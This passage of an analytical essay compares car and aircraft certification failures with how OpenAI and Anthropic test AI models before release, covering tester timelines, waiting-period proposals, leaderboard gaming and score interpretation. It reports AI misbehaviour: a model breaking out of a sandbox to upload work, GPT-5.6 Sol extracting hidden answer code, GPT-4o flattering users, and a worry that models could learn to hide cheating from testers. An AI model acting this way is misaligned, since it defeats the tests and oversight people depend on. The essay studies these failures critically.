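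Daihatsu's earliest known irregularity dated from 1989, and irregularities became more frequent from 2014. Toyota had been taking more models, mainly small cars, from other manufacturers since 2013, and said it regretted the burden this may have placed on Daihatsu. The timing fits the explanation that extra work made the problem worse, but the extra work cannot explain how the practice began more than 20 years earlier.

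The increase after 2014 may also look larger than it was. Investigators can find recent irregularities more easily, because more records survive and more of the people involved still work for the company. A company that develops more models also runs more tests, so the number of false ones could rise even if their share stayed the same. The committee's explanation is plausible, but the dates alone do not show how much of the increase came from a tighter schedule.

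After the inquiry, Daihatsu separated certification from vehicle development. Certification staff should then no longer answer to the managers whose car failed a test, which could make them more likely to report the failure. But both departments still work for a company that wants the car on sale. If the schedule left no time to repeat a test, certification staff would again have to choose between reporting a failure and keeping the launch date. Daihatsu therefore also needs to allow longer schedules or give certification staff the power to move a launch date.

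### False results and unreported ones

Daihatsu's staff gave the authorities results that did not come from the required tests. Boeing's internal documents accurately recorded the ten-second reaction, but nobody seems to have told the FAA about it. Intent is much clearer at Daihatsu, though the known harm was far greater at Boeing. It is hard to fit the wrong control unit on several models by accident, whereas a Boeing representative could have stayed silent out of misjudgement.

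The evidence that a schedule was to blame is also more direct at Daihatsu. The committee investigating Daihatsu connected the falsified tests to the timetable, while the House committee found pressure and silence at Boeing but did not establish that the pressure caused the silence. Both inquiries relied on what employees were willing to say, and Daihatsu's staff had a reason to blame the timetable for their own conduct.

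A regulator can catch false test results by taking a car from the production line and repeating the test, as the backchecks in Gujarat did with pollution readings. But at Boeing, an inspector could have checked every figure in the six documents and found nothing false. The duty to disclose in the 2020 Act addresses omissions more directly, but it still depends on someone at the company recognising that a result is important enough to send.

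## Testing before launch at OpenAI and Anthropic: months, weeks and days

Unlike an airliner, an AI model does not need a certificate from a US agency, so its developer decides when it is safe enough to release. In November 2026, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that build the models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also let outside organisations test new models before launch, but in recent years have often given them only about a week.

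### How OpenAI approves a model

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before the company uses or releases it. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. It sets thresholds, or levels of capability at which the company must add safeguards, in fields such as biology and cyberattacks. Under the version of April 2025, approval goes through these steps:

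1. Test teams measure what the model can do in each field, check the safeguards and write up the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members work for OpenAI, reviews the results and recommends what to do.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and ask for reports, and the board can reverse it.

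OpenAI also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks that includes summaries of some outsiders' findings. It usually comes out at launch, after OpenAI has decided to release the model.

OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend delaying a model but cannot require it. The chief executive can overrule the group, much as NASA's administrator overruled his chief engineer and safety chief in 2006. The board can stop a release if it learns of a problem in time, but its information comes largely from the executives whose decision it is reviewing. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly left the decision to the chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer, and required them to share their reasons with the board.

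An audit also needs a stated standard. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critical essay, objects that OpenAI had never published the standard its committee used to review safeguards for a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Even if OpenAI followed every step of its process, outsiders would not know what standard the model had met.

Outside testers are involved mainly at the first step. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work they do. Some organisations run their own tests on early checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model that may still change before release. Individual experts try the model on tasks from their own field and score how much it helped. Others review OpenAI's methods without repeating its experiments.

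OpenAI used a methods review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its own staff tried to retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks, to learn whether a malicious user could do so. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the method and results, and OpenAI changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations. Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat such work, so a review is a reasonable use of their time. But reviewers can only judge the experiments the company chose to run, so it is hard for them to find a fault that none of those experiments would reveal.

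### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already set. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Outside testers had worked with GPT-4o for much longer. According to OpenAI's system card, red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to successive versions from early March, about two and a half months before the launch, until late June, about six weeks after it. The two accounts are compatible, because red-teamers can begin on unfinished versions, while formal tests against a threshold have to wait for something close to the final model. These tests come last, so they lose the most time if training overruns and the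 launch date stays fixed. Red-teamers' findings in June came too late to affect the decision to launch in May, but they could still help OpenAI improve the safeguards.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess new models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had been tested for six months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the Financial Times account to eight people familiar with the matter, who also said that testing had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats a current tester's remark about the models' increasing power: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

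The sources attribute the change to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two complaints they had besides the shortage of days. One concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. A tester can fine-tune a model on biological data to see how much help a determined attacker could get from it, but this takes special data, computing power and outside experts. OpenAI had said it would do such tests, but according to the article it had done them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for one newer model, o3-mini, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for o3-mini itself.

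The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said automated tests had let the company balance speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly.

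Automation is a good answer to part of the criticism, but it makes relying on tests of earlier checkpoints harder to justify, because a developer can easily rerun automated tests on the final version. OpenAI has disclosed in system cards that some tests used earlier versions, unlike Daihatsu, which hid the differences between its test cars and the cars it sold. But customers still have to take OpenAI's word that the later changes did not matter.

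The six months spent testing GPT-4 are also an imperfect basis for comparison, because the model was much more capable than OpenAI's earlier ones and its testers probably spent part of that time working out what to test. Later teams could reuse their work. The anonymous sources' accounts are stronger evidence that testers felt rushed than that they missed any particular fault.

### How long outside testers had

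System cards and testers' own reports give some dates, which *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects up to April 2026. Its author compiled it with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some of the entries, but it quotes the documents it relies on. The testers include METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; SecureBio, which tests for biological risks; and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

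| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time available | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | Recruited from August 2022; length of access not stated | Early checkpoints |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch | Several, at different stages of training |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | Not stated |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not stated |
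| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | An early snapshot (AISI) |
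| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | First checkpoint on 4 November |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints, two days apart |
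| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

The figures support the claim that testing went from months to days or weeks, but they don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR also had at least 15 days with o3, the model OpenAI was about to release when the Financial Times published its report. Other testers may have had only days with o3.

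The test periods in the table are only roughly comparable because the testers did different work. Red-teamers who try a model now and then over ten weeks may spend fewer hours on it than METR does in one week. Many models are missing from the table because nobody published a figure for them. If developers are more willing to publish long test periods than short ones, the periods in the table are longer than usual.

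A European code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Of the tests in the table that covered models released after that, only METR's work on GPT-5 came close to this length. METR received its first checkpoint four weeks (20 working days) before release, but it reported preliminary results after about three weeks, and it is unclear whether METR could use the model until the launch.

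Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how a short testing period can prevent a formal assessment. Apollo received checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo judged that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop and decided not to give a formal assessment. This was honest, and signing off the model anyway would have misled people. But Anthropic could release the model without Apollo's assessment, so Apollo's decision did not delay the launch.

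Anthropic said the outside tests of Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice" and required "very rapid turnaround". Its releases also follow each other quickly. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a test of 20 working days, or four weeks, would have taken more than a third of the interval. Giving outsiders an earlier version would have let that test overlap with Anthropic's own work, but an earlier version is more likely to differ from the final one.

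### What automated tests can do in a day

The number of days spent is a weaker measure of thoroughness for an AI test than for a restaurant inspection, because a computer can test many copies of a model at once. In the earlier example of a fault that shows in 1% of runs, 300 runs gave a 95% chance of seeing it. An automated system might finish them in an hour. If OpenAI had six months to test GPT-4 and a week to test a later model, it could still have done more runs on the later one.

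Developers also increasingly use another AI model to judge which answers are faulty. According to Kumari, an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026 warned that such judges can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers and favour models from their own company. A judge may pass an answer because it contains a warning, even if dangerous instructions follow. If the judge misses a certain kind of harmful answer every time, P(find) stays at zero whether there are 300 runs or 300,000.

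Testers can quickly find some faults that seem to require lengthy testing. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after several follow-up questions, which a single-question test cannot reveal. Anthropic tests for this by having another AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model says. Each conversation lasts minutes, and a tester can run thousands in parallel.

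Other work is harder to speed up. When a model has a new ability, testers have to invent a test for it and check that it measures what they intended. Apollo had no time to do this with Opus 4.6. Testers also have to examine surprising results and rule out a fault in the test. If they find a real problem, the developer has to fix it and they have to repeat the test. A three-day period that ends just before launch leaves no time for this, so the testers are in much the same position as Daihatsu's engineers, who had to pass every crash test at the first attempt.

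Some faults appear only after a model has worked for a long time. In July 2026, OpenAI described a case from its own use of a model built for long tasks. The model was working in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to block outside access. It searched for an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and used it to upload its work to GitHub. Earlier, less persistent models had given up. Testers who stopped after half an hour would have concluded that the model stayed inside the sandbox, however many copies they ran.

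OpenAI also says that models can now work on their own for days or weeks, and that checking each action separately no longer shows the purpose of the whole series. Suppose a fault appears in 1% of tasks, and only after the model has worked on the task for a full week. Even with 100 copies running at once, a tester with six days cannot see it. A tester with 14 days can finish two rounds, or 200 runs, and has about an 87% chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.99^200). For this kind of fault, automation helps only if the testing period is longer than the task.

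Some problems also appear only when many people use a model, as happened with an update to GPT-4o in 2025. No plausible period of testing before launch would catch all such problems, so developers also have to monitor models after release.

### Models at work before release

A developer can use a new model for its own research long before releasing it, so tests timed to the launch may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model can cause harm if the company's own staff misuse it, it pursues aims its makers did not intend, or someone steals it. METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast them before training begins.

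Delaying a public launch does not reduce these dangers if internal work continues as before. *Beware delaying public deployment* makes this objection to how Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public for months in 2026, and argues that developers should also delay internal use and further development. Internal use matters more as models do more of the work of building their successors, because a fault in one model could then affect the next.

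In November 2026, several writers proposed a fixed waiting period before internal use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed that the developer send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code calculated from the model's exact contents that changes if anyone alters the model. For a set number of days afterward, the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The legally required wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that arise when many copies work together or when a model keeps memories from earlier tasks.

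The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Weaker models would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, such as the need to counter a model that was already causing damage, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early. The developer could keep training during the wait. annawang decided against also blocking training, partly because that would lead developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

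On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a voluntary "speed limit": for 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it to make future models more capable (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists "speed limits" among five principles for legislation, alongside required risk assessments, testing and auditing.

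The purpose of annawang's wait is to give testers time. Amodei's is mainly meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow, and it would do that even if nobody tested anything in the meantime. It also lets Anthropic use the new model immediately for safety and security research. This research is useful, but it can give an untested model access to sensitive systems, one of the dangers METR describes. Anyone proposing a wait to improve audits would have to specify who tests the model during it and what access they get.

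### What a wait would cost

Researchers could carry on with the previous model during a waiting period, which would limit how much it slows a company in a race. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies to each new AI model.

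Amodei had written that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not gain that much time. Their figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will improve itself, so 126 days is not a firm forecast. The reason for the small effect is good news for anyone who mainly wants more time for tests. If the best model already in use is only slightly worse than the new one, a developer loses little by giving testers a few more weeks.

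Government tests and a wait of 60 to 90 days would burden some companies more than others. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is hostile to Anthropic's plan, argues that a rich company can bear them more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. An exemption for weaker models would protect small developers only until they came close to the frontier, when the tests and the wait would most harm their ability to compete.

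### Ways round the rule

Outsiders have no way to confirm that Anthropic kept to the 14 days, which is the weakest part of its version. Tech Trenches notes that the company decides which jobs count as safety work and which make future models more capable. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but Anthropic has not promised that anyone will check the dates or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. The boundary is also blurred, because a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may make the model both safer and more capable. Amodei concedes in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

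Filing a hash of the model with an auditor would prove which version the developer had on a given date, so the auditor could tell if the developer tested one version and used another. The hash would not cover the tools and permissions the developer gives the model, and the same model can be harmless without internet access but dangerous with it. The auditor would also need logs from the developer's computers to know whether staff had used the model early.

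Tying the wait to a model's hash can discourage developers from repairing faults thoroughly. Suppose the wait is 14 days and testers find a fault on day 10. If the developer retrains the model to remove it, the model has a new hash and, on a strict reading, a new 14-day wait. If the developer leaves the fault in place and adds a filter that blocks the bad behaviour, the original wait ends four days later. The weaker repair would therefore mean a shorter wait, and testers might come under pressure to call a fault minor. annawang mentions that the clock could start from any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the one in use. That would remove the penalty for small repairs, but someone other than the developer should judge what counts as similar.

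A developer could also observe a 90-day wait but give testers only three days of access, just as a company can give its accountants a distant deadline but a budget for half the hours they need. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes a related complaint about Amodei's call for tests and audits. It says that the major developers already test their models and that this does not give the tests any power to constrain the developers. Even a thorough test during the wait would change little if the developer could use the model on the last day regardless of the result.

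### Public release as part of the wait

Two writers propose making public release a condition of internal use. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that developers use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton calculates from METR's data on Anthropic that the company's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring at least 90 days of public use before a model could help build its successor.

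Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build the next model, because a hidden fault could do more harm there. He adds that millions of users would find faults that a small team of testers would miss, and that no developer could quietly shorten their access. He accepts that companies should build safeguards against misuse, such as help with biological weapons, before release.

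Ordinary users would not reproduce all the conditions of internal research, though. Few would leave many copies of a model working for weeks with access to the systems that train its successor. A release condition could also make rushed testing worse. A late launch already costs a developer sales. Under Patel's rule it would also delay the start of the 90 days, and with them the next model, so managers would have another reason to rush pre-release tests. A minimum period for those tests, with outside testers present from the first day, would reduce that pressure.

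## When good scores outweigh a tester's doubt: GPT-4o's 2025 update and benchmark targets

More testing time helps little if the people who approve a launch rely on the wrong result. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

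OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the fault to too much weight on short-term user feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, adds that some expert testers had sensed something wrong before the launch, but that the company went ahead because the users who tried the update liked it.

### The same signal in training and in testing

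OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

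For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the ratings have 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

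Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The test relied on much the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the fault, so a more flattering model could do better on it. Adding more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this bias.

### Which checks could stop the launch

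| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users | Could block a launch | OpenAI reported no failure |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | False or misleading answers | Mainly tracked progress | Not stated |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Evidence of usefulness | Generally good |
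| A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and usage | Evidence of approval | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Advice | Some felt it was slightly off |

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The tests that could block a launch focused mainly on malicious users, not on people who take bad advice from an agreeable model.

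The expert testers worked for OpenAI, and they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. In terms of the formula for audit quality, they partly found the fault and reported their unease. The formula leaves out how much weight a report is given, and the people deciding on the launch gave this one too little. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to overrule the testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B tests.

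OpenAI's decision was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Testers probably have vague misgivings about many updates that turn out to be harmless. GPT-4o's testers, like the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, had a suspicion but no measurement to support it. Such a suspicion is a good reason to spend a few days investigating, though not to abandon an update. OpenAI described its choice as launching the update or withholding it, and did not mention a short delay to find out what felt wrong. Neither explanation mentions a launch deadline, so there is no direct evidence that haste was the cause.

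OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not say who could block a launch on these grounds or how much doubt would be enough.

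A sycophancy score in a later system card can show that OpenAI runs the test, but not that a poor score or a tester's doubts can stop a release. A launch that OpenAI delayed because its testers objected despite good scores would be better evidence.

### Choosing the most popular version

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, also depends on what users like. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which takes account of how strong each model's opponents were. On the usual scale, and ignoring ties:

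chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

Developers use a high rank as publicity, so they have a reason to aim for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and did not have to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March.

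Luck accounts for part of the advantage of testing many versions. Each score is estimated from a limited number of votes, so even identical models get different scores. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score among 27 identical models will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. These gaps are examples of the problem, but they are poor estimates of its size because the margins of error overlap in both pairs.

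LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Early luck matters less over time because the site keeps collecting votes, and LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but these depend on how much they assumed the versions would differ. Their paper also gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's lower estimate is more convincing.

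However, fresh votes do not remove the advantage of choosing the version that best suits the site's voters. LMArena considers this kind of selection desirable because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if voters prefer accurate and useful answers, but OpenAI's A/B test showed that people can also like a model that flatters them. LMArena first replied to the paper that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company can test dozens of versions and then pick the highest scorer for publication.

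Training on the leaderboard's own data can also raise a score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but other tasks benefited little. LMArena replied that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes. Still, a large gain on one test with little improvement elsewhere fits Goodhart's law.

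Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had entered its own models in the ranking, while LMArena was defending that ranking. LMArena denied favouring large companies and said any developer could test as many versions as LMArena's system could handle.

### Meta's entry and Meta's reply

Meta also entered an unreleased version of Llama 4 Maverick, which it had tuned for conversation and labelled "Experimental". In a statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

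Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta was also accused, more seriously, of training Llama 4 on test questions. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, called this "simply not true" and attributed the uneven quality users saw to early technical problems.

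Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. His account supports the charge that Meta chose model versions to suit the tests, but not the charge that it trained models on test questions.

The Llama 4 episode concerns how good the model seemed to customers. A Chatbot Arena score does not measure whether a model could help with a biological attack, and the episode is not evidence that Meta hid a safety problem. It is relevant to safety because a developer can test one version of a product and release another, as Daihatsu did with its airbag control units.

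Under a policy updated in September 2025, LMArena lists only generally available models on its leaderboard. This lets customers try the model behind a score, but a company can still choose which of many private versions to release. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena also planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every private score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Publishing the scores would show customers how many attempts a company had needed to reach its rank.

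### When a low score is the good result

A developer gains from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. If a model stays below a threshold in the developer's safety framework, the developer can release it without stronger safeguards, which cost money and may delay the launch. The developer can get a low score without falsifying anything, by giving the model vague instructions, few tools or little time, or by testing a version that refuses dangerous requests. A determined attacker may find better instructions, get around the refusals and keep trying.

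A model that completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts will fail a single-attempt test 90% of the time, but it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. A developer could truthfully report either that the model usually fails or that it can do the task.

Tools and instructions can affect a model's results as much as the number of attempts. In one test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 speed up a piece of code. The model made the code up to 190 times faster with the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 therefore seemed capable of about a working day of expert work with the standard scaffold and more than a working week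 with the experimental one. Anthropic published both results, but a developer that had tried only the standard scaffold would not have known about the higher one.

Opus 4.6 also came close to the threshold on a test of software repairs, solving an average of 21.24 of 45 problems against a threshold of 22.5. One near miss is much weaker evidence of manipulation than the clustering of pollution readings below the limit in Gujarat. Anthropic also had little to gain from a score below the threshold, because it had already adopted the security measures that crossing it would require.

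### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even an outside tester with no wish for a low score may have to make a choice that determines the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

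METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because doing so removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

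The results differ so much because they depend on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the tester leaves those attempts out. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so whether these tasks are within it depends on the scoring rule.

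Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have managed the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with a task it has not shown it can do, although finding a hidden answer also takes skill. Leaving the attempts out can distort the sample if the model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks.

If a safety framework set a threshold at 40 hours, Sol would be below it under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative. Even under the usual rule, the result may depend on how the evaluator words prompts and task instructions, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats. The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, would also have made Sol look unremarkable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that figure roughly level with Opus 4.6, released months earlier.

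METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on METR's judgement, the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

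A model could meet a target for reducing cheating by hiding its cheating better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported this. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection. Testers would then need access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether it had become more honest or better at hiding.

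### Sixteen employees in place of a test

Many tests of dangerous abilities are reassuring only while models fail them. A model that cannot finish an eight-hour programming task probably cannot replace a researcher, but finishing the task does not show that it could do the whole job. Evaluators call a test saturated when models score too well for the results to be useful. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. It was also the company's first model to pass the lower thresholds on all six computational tasks in a biology test set.

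Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. If it could, Anthropic's policy required the company to make a case that it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful aims of their own. Opus 4.6 had saturated the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

Sixteen people answered a survey question about whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five whose answers pointed to a higher risk. It reported that each of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model after reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

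There was good reason to question some of these answers because they were inconsistent, such as saying that the model could replace a researcher but was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human help. But Anthropic describes no similar follow-up that would have let the other 11 change their answers. If one person in five misunderstood the question, about two of those 11 did too, and checking only the worrying answers can correct false alarms but would miss answers that were wrongly reassuring.

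METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic used the survey in a later report. METR learned that one of the five never directly said the model was below the threshold. The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but warned that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey.

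METR considered the answer options a more serious problem than the follow-up. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer. Describing the abilities in the survey as ones "we don't expect to see" may also have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count against the model. It expected a model at the threshold to get many of them in most areas of its research, so people could disagree about whether five out of 16 was many.

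Staff who use a model every day know things about it that an automated test cannot measure. The survey respondents noted, for instance, that Opus 4.6 had trouble revising its plans when it received new information. Staff are less reliable at estimating how much the model helps them. The respondents' estimates of their productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR doubts that people judge such effects accurately, partly because of its own randomised trials with software developers.

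Anthropic openly called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It chose to prepare the risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, but published it on 10 February, five days after releasing Opus 4.6. METR later agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That record of public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to launch.

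METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

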